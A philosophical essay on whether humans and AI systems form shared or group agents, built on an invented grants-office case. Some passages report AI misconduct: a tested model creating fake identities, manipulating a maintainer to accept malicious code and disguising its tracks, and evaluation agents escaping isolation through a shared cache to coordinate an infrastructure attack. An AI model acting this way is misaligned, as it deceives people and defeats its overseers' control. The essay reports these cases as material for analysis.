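# Shared Agency and Group Agency in Human-AI Teams

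## Three ways to describe a human-AI team

Shared agency is the agency that people exercise when they do something together, such as painting a house or performing a dance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle that shows how this differs from a sum of separate acts. When rain starts, picnickers scattered across a park all run to the same shelter. In another version, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, and only they are acting together. Group agency is a stronger notion. It belongs to an organisation, such as a company, a court or a state, that pursues its own goals in addition to those its members pursue. Philosophers developed both ideas for groups of humans, but the ideas now bear on teams of people and AI systems, where each side may keep changing what the other does until it is hard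 to say who controls the result.

In an invented case, a public grants office can fund about one in ten of the local projects that apply, and one official and one AI system decide together which to fund. The system scores and ranks every application and drafts a short reason for each score. The official reads from the top of the list, accepts most of the ranking, overrules some of it and notes why. The system adjusts its later scores to fit her notes, and she learns which phrases in a note shift the next ranking. As the rankings come to match her taste, she stops reading past the first forty applications. After eight months, the office funds many small projects with a local partner and hardly any large ones. Neither her original guidelines nor the system's original settings contained this preference.

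One way to describe the office is as a single agent, the official, using an elaborate instrument. She then controls the funding, and the drift towards small projects is either her choice or her failure to keep the instrument adjusted. A second way is as two agents, the official and the system, acting together and dividing control between them. For any particular grant, it then makes sense to ask whose judgment prevailed, even if the records are too poor to settle it. A third way is to treat the official and the system as parts of one agent, which funds the projects. The taste for small projects could then be a goal of the pair, and control could belong to the pair as a whole, so that "which of the two decided?" has no correct answer. This third description could also apply to much larger groups. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox imagines a future Boeing where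 AI engineers, managers and quality inspectors work alongside human ones, and calls a group whose members include both humans and AI systems a "mixed group".

Writers who forecast extreme concentrations of power usually consider only two outcomes, human control and AI control. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats a seizure of power by AI systems and a seizure by the people who control them as separate problems. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares the two. If a combination of people and machines can hold control, these two categories leave out a case.

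### Tools, teammates and joint activity

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued over similar descriptions because they want to know which one leads designers to build better systems. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reviewed the argument and found three camps.

Ben Shneiderman is the best-known advocate of treating AI systems as tools, or "supertools". He wants to combine high automation with high human control, so that the person previews what the system would do, selects and starts an action, and then manages its execution. Sarkar, who also defends the tool view, points out that nobody describes a carpenter as collaborating with a hammer. Critics reply that this camp's standard examples (digital cameras, satellite navigation, surgical robots) are too simple to support conclusions about tasks in which person and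 machine both do demanding cognitive work in parallel. The work in the grants office is of this harder kind.

Researchers who prefer to speak of teammates disagree about what a system must do to count as one. Groom and Nass (2007) require teammates to share mental models and a common goal, put the group's needs above their own, welcome their dependence on each other, know and fulfil their roles, and trust one another. Others require only that a system make decisions within some domain, cope with novel problems and coordinate with the people around it. Still others model human-AI teams on search-and-rescue dogs and their handlers, since a dog can be a useful member of a team without much resembling a person.

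The joint-activity camp avoids both labels. It goes back to a 1985 paper by Woods on "joint cognitive systems", and it takes the whole team as its unit of analysis and measures the team's performance. McCarthy cites an experiment by Duros and colleagues on identifying chemical compounds with certain properties. Chemists alone were correct about 66% of the time, the machine alone about 72%, and the machine about 76% when the chemists' intuition guided its data-gathering. This camp measures the team as a whole without claiming that the team is a single agent. A researcher can measure what the official and the system achieve jointly while holding that only the official is an agent, just as one can time a cyclist and a bicycle together.

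If the official feels that she has a colleague, that doesn't settle the matter either. McCarthy reviews evidence that people attribute minds and intentions to machines with very little prompting, so the feeling is weak evidence.

### What makes something an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List gives a functional definition of an agent, based on what a system does, whatever it is made of. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode goals for how things should be, and the capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, guided by its representations.

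Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the definition with a small robot that first appeared in List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*. The robot's only goal is to keep the objects on a table top upright. Its receptors scan the glasses, cups and bottles there. When a bottle lies on its side, the robot moves to it, grasps it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. It can fail because odd lighting gives it a false representation of where the bottle is, or because it knocks the bottle off the table despite representing it correctly. Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun but copes with no variation beyond the sun's angle. The sunflower is not an agent, because an agent must keep pursuing its goal when circumstances vary in more significant ways, using different means if necessary.

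The grants system easily meets this standard. It represents applications, works towards a ranking of a certain kind, and copes with applications unlike any it has scored before. But the standard is low, and in *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) recommend thinking of agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They are willing to count a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner as agents with low profiles. If they are right, there may be no sharp line between an instrument and a partner, and the grants system could become less like an instrument and more like a partner as its developers extend its capacities.

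AI systems in 2026 already have much higher profiles than the robot with the bottles. In a July 2026 update of their paper, Chai and Railton list systems that pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an episode that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute disclosed after cyber-security tests of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. In pursuit of its assigned goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of goals that nobody had explicitly programmed. One episode in a test proves little about how often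 such things happen, but it does show behaviour that a simple tool such as a hammer is incapable of. Chai and Railton observe that in most cases people still set the final goal and the system works out the sub-goals and the plan. The official can therefore still defend the instrument description to some extent, by claiming that everything the system does serves an end she gave it.

Other philosophers define agency differently. Enactivists tie it to the way living things maintain themselves, and require an agent to have norms set by its own conditions of existence. Fourie reports that two enactivists, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude that current large language models are not agents. On their view, the official is the only agent in the grants office, and the system is an instrument, however sophisticated it becomes. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes a tension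 around the way computer scientists use "agent" and "agentic". Calling a product an agent is not evidence that it is one. The functional definition has one clear advantage here because it applies in the same terms to a person, a machine and an organisation, so we can ask whether the official, the system and the pair each meet it.

An agent in this sense need not be conscious. List counts companies and sophisticated AI systems as agents, while regarding conscious AI as very hypothetical. By contrast, the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, in Fourie's summary, holds that only beings with conscious minds literally have beliefs and purposes, and that groups have them merely in an "as if" sense. Anyone who agrees with Velasquez can still use the functional definition to predict what the pair will do, but should treat talk of the pair's goals as figurative.

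List reserves the term "moral agency" for agents that can also judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments. In Storrs-Fox's example, a dog that dirties a carpet is not guilty of anything, even though it pursues goals. Likewise, the grants system might rank applications skilfully without understanding why it would be unfair to favour one district.

Legal personhood is a status that the law confers, and it allows the holder to have rights and duties. Fourie distinguishes it from legal agency, the ability of a legal person to change rights and duties by acting. A newborn child, for example, is a legal person but cannot make a contract. A parliament could make the grants system a legal person without changing its code, and in 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The official and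 the system could also form a single agent without the law recognizing that agent as a person.

### Why close cooperation is not enough

The official and the system could work together smoothly for years and still be two agents. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water. They act together and share an intention in Michael Bratman's sense, in which shared intentions are built from interlocking individual ones, but they do not make up a further agent. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, one could only guess what plan they would have come up with, because nothing about the group determines it. A company or a church, by contrast, has standing procedures for making new plans as circumstances change, and those procedures stay in place when staff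 change. List likewise denies that workers become a group agent merely by striking together.

Group agency can also exist without much shared agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose physics research the United States funds in order to win the space race. The student is part of the larger entity but cares only about a career and a mortgage. Similarly, the AI grants system need not care about public benefit for the pair to pursue it. Pettit does require human members to knowingly accept the part that the organisation gives them. But he also agrees that ant colonies pursue discernible goals as a single agent would, although no ant has any discretion over its part. An AI system may fall somewhere between an ant and a human member, and Pettit's account, which defines group agency as something human beings exercise, does not settle where.

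There is a case for calling the official and the system in the grants office a single agent if the pair has a settled way of revising its priorities that holds up when circumstances change. For example, the government might halve the budget, a flood might make emergency repairs urgent, or a colleague might take over while the official is on leave. The change of official is an especially hard test because it replaces half of the pair. If the official and the system would each improvise separately in such cases, they are partners at most. List adds that we have provisional grounds to believe in a group agent when we cannot make sense of the group's behaviour without one. If the official's goals and the system's goals together explain every grant, we have no reason to attribute further goals to the pair.

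*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that human-machine systems can be collective agents and offers three criteria: the parts have aligned goals, contribute complementary abilities and interact in a stable way. One objection is that a careful accountant and a well-made spreadsheet come close to meeting all three. The paper replies that some contributions are part of the collective's thinking while others only support it. This distinction is needed, but the three criteria do not draw it. Drawing it requires something like Pettit's demand for flexibility across circumstances, and perhaps also some unity of purpose, which Shea requires of AI agents in *Representation and Agency*. The grants office may well lack unity of purpose. The official wants good projects, while a system that learns from her notes may aim only at rankings she will approve, and these aims lead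 to different rankings whenever she is tired, rushed or wrong.

### Being one agent and sharing control

Even if the pair does pass, one of its parts could still control it. Control here means the capacity to settle an outcome according to one's own goals and to keep it on course when circumstances change. Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes a simple model in which the members of a group accept one spokesperson, whose word determines what the group believes and wants. Such a group can pursue its goals flexibly, as an agent must, yet one person controls it. (Pettit concedes that one might equally describe it as a single powerful individual with obedient helpers.) The official could hold that position by setting priorities that the system then applies all year, or the system could hold it if she had come to sign whatever it put at the top of the list. Pettit insists that the members "remain ultimately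 in charge" even when a group forms its views through a procedure and so ends up with a view that most of them reject.

When the parts of a system lose control of an outcome, the whole does not always gain it. Many people pursuing their own projects may together cause severe environmental damage that none of them intends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the polluters seem too loosely connected to intend it as a group. Neither the individuals nor any larger agent controls the damage. The grants office's tendency to favor small projects could be a similar by-product. The official's notes shift the scores, the scores change what she reads, and the pattern grows without anyone or anything aiming at it. One way to find out would be to watch what happens when small applicants stop applying. If the pattern fades, nothing was maintaining it. If the office responds by shortening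 its forms and extending its deadlines until the small projects return, something is maintaining it, and we would still need to find out whether that is the official, the system or the two of them together.

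## Shared intention between a person and an AI system

Suppose the official in the grants office says of herself and the AI system, "We intend to fund the best local projects." Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention explains what would make that sentence true. Butterfill's lecture *Joint Action* calls it the best developed theory of shared intention.

Bratman starts from ordinary intentions. Someone who intends to paint a house buys paint and turns down conflicting plans. A shared intention similarly coordinates several people's actions and further planning, and it gives them a framework for bargaining when they disagree about details. Bratman holds that ordinary individual intentions can do all this if they are connected in the right way. On his view, individual planners who know enough about each other's minds need nothing fundamentally new to sing a duet or build a boat together.

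Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a commentary on Bratman's 2014 book, sets out the conditions in full. Slightly simplified, two parties share an intention to do something (call it J) and act on it when:

1. Each intends that they do J.
2. Each intends that they do J by way of both their intentions, and by way of sub-plans that mesh.
3. The two intentions depend on each other, so that each party keeps its own only while the other does. Both parties believe this, and believe that they will succeed if they both persist.
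4. All of this is common knowledge: each party knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
5. The intentions lead to J through mutual responsiveness, with each party adjusting to what the other is doing and planning in pursuit of J.

Bratman offers these five conditions as sufficient for acting together, so a pair that misses one might still be acting together in some other way.

### The grants office, condition by condition

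The official clearly has intentions, but it is less clear whether the system does. Ward and co-authors have proposed a formal definition of the intention with which an agent acts, based on its reasons for choosing a decision, and they use it to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. On this kind of approach, the grants system can have intentions in a functional sense, because it has states that play the role of intentions, whatever else it may lack. Others look inside the model, and the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's 2026 episode *Iwan Williams* discusses whether language models contain representations that resemble intentions as distinct from beliefs. The unity of purpose that Shea asks of AI agents also matters, because a system whose aims shifted with the wording of each request would not hold an intention long enough to plan around it.

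Even if the system has intentions, it meets Bratman's first condition only if it intends that *they*, the system and the official, fund projects. It might do so if it planned for both of them, for instance by setting aside certain applicants for the official to visit and rescoring them after she reports back. But a simpler description fits the office equally well: the system intends to produce a ranking, and the official intends to use the ranking to fund projects. Whether present AI agents meet the first condition remains disputed. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, claims that current systems form no "we-intentions" and create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. In support it cites a 2004 article by Floridi and Sanders, which can't tell us much about systems built two decades later.

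The official could fail it too. If she thinks of the system as an elaborate filter, she doesn't intend that the two of them do anything, so they share no intention, however capable the system becomes.

Ludwig explains the need for the second condition with four neighbours whose flats open onto a courtyard. Each knows that the other three practise the national anthem at six o'clock with the windows open, and each plans to join in, unaware that the others have the same plan. All four intend that they sing the anthem together, and they do, but not intentionally, because nobody's plan treats the others as sharing it. The sub-plans must also mesh, meaning that it must be possible to carry out both together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people each intend that they paint a house, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over, so they don't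 share an intention to paint it. Ludwig adds that the mesh can be imperfect. Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, misunderstand each other about where Jake should start, and still paint the house together.

In the grants office, the system revises its scores to fit the official's notes, and she reads in the order of its ranking. Their sub-plans mesh, and the system acts to keep them meshed, so it meets this part of the condition in the functional sense. It is harder to tell whether the system intends to succeed by way of her intention or only treats her notes as data about which scores to give.

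A case in Butterfill's lecture shows why this difference matters. Ayesha and Ahmed can each tilt a table along one axis only. She wants the ball on it to hit a red square, and he wants it to hit a blue cross. Each can take the other's plan into account and both can succeed, but they are not acting together, because each treats the other's intentions merely as obstacles to work around or opportunities to exploit. Another pair could use the same table, share a single target, and still treat each other this way. They would meet Bratman's conditions, yet they seem not to be acting together either. If that is right, Bratman's conditions are not even sufficient. The grants office has come close to this case. The system learns which rankings win approval, the official learns which phrases in a note will shift the next ranking, and if that is all they do, each is only steering the other.

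The third condition makes the two intentions depend on each other. If the system began to rank applications for some other purpose, the official would presumably give up on choosing projects with it. In the opposite direction the dependence is weaker. If she lost interest, the system would go on scoring for as long as the office kept it running, and it would do the same for her successor. A developer could make it pause whenever she stopped responding, and it would then meet the condition in the functional sense. (Margaret Gilbert, in *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, raises a problem about whether such dependence makes cooperation stable even among humans.)

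The common knowledge condition is also disputed. The official and the system have access to the same guidelines, notes and rankings, and the system may represent the fact that she knows how it uses her notes. But *Acting with AI* denies that an AI system can take part in genuine common knowledge. In this office, what the official doesn't know is the more obvious problem, and the condition would fail even if the system understood her perfectly. She doesn't know whether the system aims at good projects or at her approval, and since she stopped reading past the first forty applications, she has had little idea what it does with the rest.

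The system comes closest to fully meeting the fifth condition, since it responds to every note and she responds to every ranking. But Bratman also wants each party to respond to what the other is planning, and some AI agents have struggled with that. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) tested whether language-model agents could infer a partner's goal from an indirect request. In one scenario, agents handed over a red key, as the partner had asked, but didn't account for the partner's next step, retrieving a gem. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did better when given worked examples that connected intentions to actions. Both models are now old, so the result is more useful for deciding which ability to test than for judging what current agents can do. The two parties' responses to each other also have to serve the joint goal. The office's drift towards small projects may be a case where two parties constantly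 respond to each other and still move away from their original goal.

Ludwig argues that the third and fourth conditions are unnecessary. When the stakes are high, people might attempt something together with little confidence that they will succeed or that the others will persist. If their intentions succeed in the way they intended, they have acted together. Adding the missing beliefs to a sufficient list of conditions would leave it sufficient, but so would adding any irrelevant condition, so this does not show that the beliefs are necessary. Ludwig accepts that the extra conditions help to keep a shared intention stable. Bratman concedes that mutual responsiveness is not always necessary, since two singers can perform a duet together even if neither would help the other through a mistake. If Ludwig is right, the grants system's trouble with common knowledge matters less than it seems,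 and the case depends mainly on whether the system intends that it and the official fund projects, and intends this to happen partly through the official's own intention.

### Partners or instruments

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, sets a less demanding standard for collaboration. An automated car pursues goals while following traffic rules, and defers to someone who can stop it or take over. Nyholm calls this supervised and deferential agency, and points out that small children have it too. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. But if the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks that the child does it properly, Nyholm counts them as acting together, even though the child does most of the work, because the child is serving a goal that the parent set. Similarly, the car doesn't choose to go to the grocery store, and its passenger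 or makers can intervene, so it is collaborating with humans who are in charge, as is a military robot under its commanders. Nyholm uses this to argue that people usually remain responsible for what such machines do, just as an adult who robs a bank with a gun-wielding child is the one responsible for the robbery.

Philosophers who hold what we can call the instrument view agree with Nyholm about the car's agency but deny that the car and its passenger act together. The passenger may intend to get home by using the car, while the car, in the functional sense, intends to drive to a certain address. Neither has to intend that *they* drive home, so the car can do its job perfectly and still fail Bratman's first condition, even though Bratman's account is one of the easier ones for a machine to satisfy. Nyholm could object that Bratman's account is meant for equals, whereas the car works under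 orders. But Scott Shapiro has shown how to extend the account to a chain of command, where the person in charge intends the subordinate to adopt orders as sub-plans, the subordinate intends to adopt them, and both know this. Even then, the two must share an activity, and supervision does not guarantee that they do.

On the instrument view, people use AI systems roughly as farmers use oxen and police officers use sniffer dogs. An ox is an agent, but a farmer can still use it as an instrument. Evidence that the system is an agent therefore no longer counts against the first description of the grants office, in which the official is using an elaborate tool.

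Nyholm's criterion does seem too generous. An ox at the plough serves a goal that someone else set, under the eye of someone who can stop it, but few people would say that the ox and the farmer are acting together in the way that two farmers might. The child with the rake seems different because a child can understand that the family is clearing the garden, not because the child is supervised. The instrument view also has a limitation. It shows that a machine can be useful without sharing an intention, and that most machines probably have no need to share one, but it doesn't rule out that some machine could. Its defenders leave open that an AI system with the right functional architecture might.

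Both sides had cars and military robots in mind, and AI agents have changed since. A car can take its passenger home without representing anything that the passenger plans to do. An agent that works with someone on a long project has to leave some decisions to that person, anticipate them, and revise its plan if it anticipated wrongly. Such an agent would benefit from having intentions about what the two of them will do, so the argument from the car carries less weight here. Many deployments still look like the use of an instrument, though. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), which presents a dataset on how people collaborate, observes that in many current settings language-model agents respond to instructions without actively inferring their partners' intentions as the work goes on.

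Recent agents create a different problem for Nyholm, whose account applies only while people can supervise the machine. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, describe an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its evaluation environments from one another, but they noticed each other's traces in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of the cache into a message board. The evaluation organisation METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board within a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It would be strange to say that these agents were collaborating with the people who started them. Nyholm accepts that a machine outside human control is not a collaborator, so the incident is consistent with the account,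 but it shows that the account covers fewer of today's systems than it covered in 2017.

The official in the grants office only partly supervises the system. For the forty applications she reads, she is the kind of supervisor Nyholm describes. She has the power to intervene in the others, but she never sees anything that would lead her to do so.

### Weaker forms of acting together

Some philosophers think that classifying an AI system as either a full partner or a mere instrument leaves out the most interesting cases. Strasser argued in *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?* (2015) that a participant in collective action may need only goals and certain social and cognitive abilities, such as anticipating what others will do and coordinating with them. Such a participant might not need a theory of other minds.

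In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby (2023) develop this into a notion of minimal joint action. They reject the view, which they find in Donald Davidson, that acting intentionally requires a large, coherent network of beliefs and desires, since infants seem to do things with their parents before they have one. They also reject John Searle's view that only biological creatures can have intentions. The partners in minimal joint action can be very unequal, and the requirements for the human and the machine differ. They think the machine's role calls for its own kind of explanation, the "AI-stance". People who adopt it treat the machine as fully rational about means but as having no capacity to reason about ends. The machine may be so much better than its human partner at finding a route to a goal that the human defers to it completely, but it can't compare goals or reconsider them.

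This would explain how the grants office divides its work. The official can leave the scoring to the system because it is better than she is at comparing hundreds of applications, but only she could ask whether the office should prefer small projects.

Strasser and Wilby also think the machine's limitation is an obstacle to full joint action. Following Bratman, they say that both partners must intend the end. If one of two people making hollandaise sauce is doing so at gunpoint, the two are not truly collaborating. They argue that a machine gets its ends from its designers or users, so it's not clear that it can intend an end at all. This argument confuses intending an end with choosing it. A decorator whose employer sends her to paint a house did not choose the end, but she can intend it and share the intention with a colleague. The cook at gunpoint is different because she has ends of her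 own that conflict with making the sauce, and the grants system may have none. The inability to reconsider ends would matter more for the bargaining that a shared intention is supposed to make possible. If the official proposed funding fewer but larger projects, a partner should be able to give reasons for or against it, but Strasser and Wilby's machine could only carry out whatever she decided. They expected this limitation to last a long time because they thought choosing and evaluating ends would require artificial general intelligence. The July 2026 incident gives some reason to doubt that expectation, although the attack may have been a means to tasks that people had set.

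Another approach sorts interactions between people and machines into four types, based on whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether humans have anticipated everything it might do. In *coordination*, they share no goal, but each takes account of the other. For example, a virus scanner might pause when the user needs the computer's memory. In *collaboration*, they share a goal that the human has set, and humans have worked out the machine's options in advance. In *cooperation*, the human again sets the goal, but the machine can do things that nobody foresaw. Proponents of this taxonomy imagine a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet that keeps taking winding routes through the shade. Scientists on Earth can't explain this until, months later, they discover energy fields that make the shaded routes more efficient. The fourth type, *social partnership*, requires partners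 who can treat each other as ends in themselves, which the proponents believe takes consciousness on both sides.

The grants office is a case of cooperation, since the office set the goal and nobody foresaw the preference for small projects. Even a defender of the instrument view could accept this classification, because on this taxonomy a cooperating machine is a partner in a weak sense but remains a tool. Consciousness does not settle whether a person and a machine can share an intention either, at least for those who accept the functional definition of agency. The taxonomy's demand for consciousness bears more on whether we can trust or betray a machine than on whether a person and a machine can jointly plan something and do it.

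### Coordination without an intention to coordinate

If the official and the system consistently achieve things that neither could achieve alone, that may not be good evidence that they share an intention. The main experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues gives a reason for caution. It involves only AI agents and tests whether they will coordinate when nobody has told them that there is anyone to coordinate with.

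Each run had four agents, all copies of the same model. Two held halves of one calculation, and the other two had unrelated sums. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and its partner had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Each knew that the final answer was the product of the two totals, but neither had the other's number. All four could save and read notes in a store. Their instructions described it as a convenience for their own work and did not mention other agents. In this run, all four looked at the store, found it empty, and saved their own results. The two partners then looked again, read each other's totals, and both submitted the right answer, 1326.

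The researchers tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an agent read another agent's entry in all 50 runs, and both partners got the right answer in 48. With Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, no agent read another's entry in any of 100 runs. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote down their intermediate results. Once an agent saw another agent's entry in a list of the store's contents, it read the entry in 493 of 501 runs across the original experiment and its replication. For the replication, a second researcher in the same group rebuilt the whole set-up from a written protocol. The overall pattern held, although one model's rate was 28 percentage points lower and invalid replies made another's impossible to estimate.

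Two further tests, which both researchers ran, show that the coordination depended on a shared store and on an ordinary reminder about good working habits. When each agent instead had a private store that looked exactly like the shared one, GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 runs to none in the original set-up, and from 47 to none in the rebuilt one. The reminder was a clause telling the agents to check their workspace again before submitting. When the researchers removed it, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both set-ups.

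Abrahamsson and colleagues found no evidence that the agents meant to leave results for each other. GPT-6 Astra's agents wrote about as often in private stores as in shared ones. With the reminder, they wrote in all 50 runs of each kind, and without it, in the original set-up, they wrote in 27 and 28 runs respectively. No agent could tell which kind of store it had, so the similar rates are consistent with agents keeping notes for themselves. The researchers also searched the recorded reasoning of the 381 agents that held half of a calculation and read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned any other party, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. Of those 21 mentions, 20 came before the agent had seen anything another agent had written, so in those cases the idea must have come from the wording of the task. The study shows that one agent's output reached another and changed what it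 did. To find out whether agents ever write in order to be read, researchers would have to vary what the writer knows about its readers.

In Bratman's terms, there is no sign that these agents intended to succeed through a partner's intention, since hardly any of them seem to have considered that a partner might exist. Yet the best of them succeeded almost every time, so joint success alone is poor evidence of a shared intention. The tasks were tiny and no humans took part, but the grants office has a similar structure. The official leaves notes that change the system's scores, and the system leaves scores and reasons that change what she reads. To test whether the system writes its reasons for her, the office could tell it that nobody will read the reasons for one batch of applications. If the reasons became shorter or stopped appealing to her known preferences, this would suggest that the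 system normally takes its reader into account, but it would not show that the system intends that the two of them fund projects.

### Why a shared intention still leaves two agents

If a future version of the system and the official both met all of Bratman's conditions, the office would contain two agents with a shared intention. Each condition describes an intention or belief of one party, or a relation between the two, and none introduces a third party with intentions of its own. Bratman designed them this way because, as Ludwig explains, he wants to show that people can act together without any irreducible group-level agent.

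The official's use of "we" doesn't change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports another of Ludwig's proposals, that a sentence such as "we funded the project" can mean that one event had more than one agent. The sentence can then be true without "we" naming a further agent that did the funding.

Bratman's account therefore supports the second description of the grants office, as two agents who divide control. Those who think that the official and the system form a single agent need a different argument. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency*, for example, relies on its own three criteria rather than Bratman's conditions. Their view could still be right if the pair fails Bratman's conditions, because group agency may not require shared intentions, as the ant colonies suggest.

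## Joint commitment and reasoning as a team

Bratman builds shared intention out of two agents' separate intentions. Others think that people who act together have something that belongs to them jointly from the start. Margaret Gilbert thinks it is a commitment that binds them as one. Raimo Tuomela and the economists who study "team reasoning" think it is a point of view from which each participant asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" On either account, the official and the system in the grants office might be closer to being a single agent.

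### How people commit themselves jointly

Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* begins with José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta can demand an explanation or tell him off, which a passer-by has no standing to do. If he announces that he is going home, she may feel that he should have got her agreement first. This holds even if neither wants to reach the bank. Marta may secretly plan to start a quarrel on the way, and José to complain about his knee, but getting to the bank is still their collective goal.

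Gilbert's explanation is that José and Marta are jointly committed. Two people form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know that both have done so. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) gives an example in which Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she answers "Yes! Let's." Bob's question alone commits nobody, but Lily's answer completes the joint commitment. People can also agree to let one of them settle things later, as when Jane tells Tom to decide where they go and he says "Okay!" The parties commit themselves to having a goal "as a body", which means they must act and speak so that together they resemble, as far as they can, a single person with that goal.

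Bob and Lily made their commitment together, so neither can cancel it alone. Compare Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and scolds herself when she notices. Her decision binds her until she changes her mind, but she can do that whenever she likes because she alone made it. The rule that joint commitments must be cancelled jointly is a default, and people can agree to something looser. Patty and Fred, for example, meet on Fifth Avenue and walk along together on the understanding that either may stop at any time.

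Joint authorship also explains the standing to rebuke. Marta helped settle what José ought to do, so he owes it to her to keep walking, and she has the authority to rebuke him if he doesn't. It may still be wiser for her to ask him gently what is wrong. The obligation doesn't have to be moral. Two burglars can owe it to each other, in Gilbert's sense, to turn up for a burglary that neither should commit.

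Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed a "plural subject", but denies that their commitment creates a new centre of consciousness. Being a plural subject also requires much less than being a group agent. Bob and Lily become a plural subject as soon as they agree to dance, even if they have no way of making new plans when the music stops. If the official and the system were a plural subject, they would have a goal that did not depend on what either wanted separately, but they might not pursue it as flexibly as an agent must.

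### Gilbert's objection to Bratman

On Bratman's account, each party keeps its intention only while the other does. Gilbert thinks this is too fragile. She imagines a customer who wants to buy human-like creatures to carry tables and play string quartets. One firm builds them to Bratman's design. If a creature's intentions are of the ordinary kind, it can drop them whenever it changes its mind, and then its partner's intention lapses too. If it can't drop them at will, they are a new kind of intention, which Bratman wanted to avoid. The firm could add a moral sense, but a creature persuaded by Ayn Rand might then decide that it may leave whenever it likes. A rival firm offers creatures that understand joint commitment. They know that they can't cancel the arrangement alone, and that their partners may rebuke them if they walk off.

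The customer buys from the rival, but the rival's creatures are more reliable only if they care about what they owe, because a creature can break a commitment that it knows it can't cancel. Bratman can also reply that ordinary intentions are fairly stable, because planners with limited time don't reopen every question. Gilbert's objection works better as a point about when a partner has grounds for complaint. When one of Bratman's creatures leaves, its partner loses something useful but has no grievance, unless leaving was morally wrong. That seems right for the grants office, since few people would think the official had wronged the system if she gave up on it tomorrow.

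### Whether an AI system can be a party

The system can produce the words "Yes, let's." *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that either chatbots aren't really speaking when they produce such words, and we are mistaken about what their output is, or we need a broader notion of responsibility that covers them.

Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that an AI system can never be an authentic "other" with whom someone shares an intention. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. In a group, someone else can hold part of this knowledge. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but can refer the question "Why?" to the captain, who does. A playwright and an actor can rely on each other in the same way. If the playwright replaces the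 actor with an AI voice, Zhang and Varshney think the playwright no longer has anyone to refer the question to. Following the philosopher Sebastian Rödl, they hold that joint action requires each participant to be conscious of the other's consciousness, and that improving an AI system's simulation of this would not meet the requirement.

The argument needs two premises: that AI systems are not conscious, and that only conscious beings can exchange reasons. Zhang and Varshney say little to support either. The sailor needs a captain who knows the plan, can explain it, and would change it for a good reason, and it isn't obvious that this requires consciousness. Companies make agreements and answer for them without being conscious, although conscious people speak for them, so a defender could say that consciousness is still required somewhere. Zhang and Varshney also describe AI-assisted tasks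 as static, which doesn't fit a system that revises its scores after every note.

The parties to a joint commitment have obligations to each other. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers respect one another, and that we ought to respect those who respect us in this way. Almotahari holds that we don't owe language models such respect, and concludes that they are not cooperative speakers. But anyone who is unsure what we owe language models can't use this argument, and Anthropic is unsure. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as uncertain whether its model Claude has well-being, and The Decoder reports that Claude's "constitution", which describes the character Anthropic wants it to have, includes commitments from the company to the model.

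The rights Gilbert describes are not moral rights, so a system might hold one even if the system itself didn't matter morally. Suppose the grants system told the official, "We agreed that you would read every application, and you stop at forty." She could take this as a useful alert, but it would be a rebuke in Gilbert's sense only if she had to answer to the system itself, not just to her employer or the applicants.

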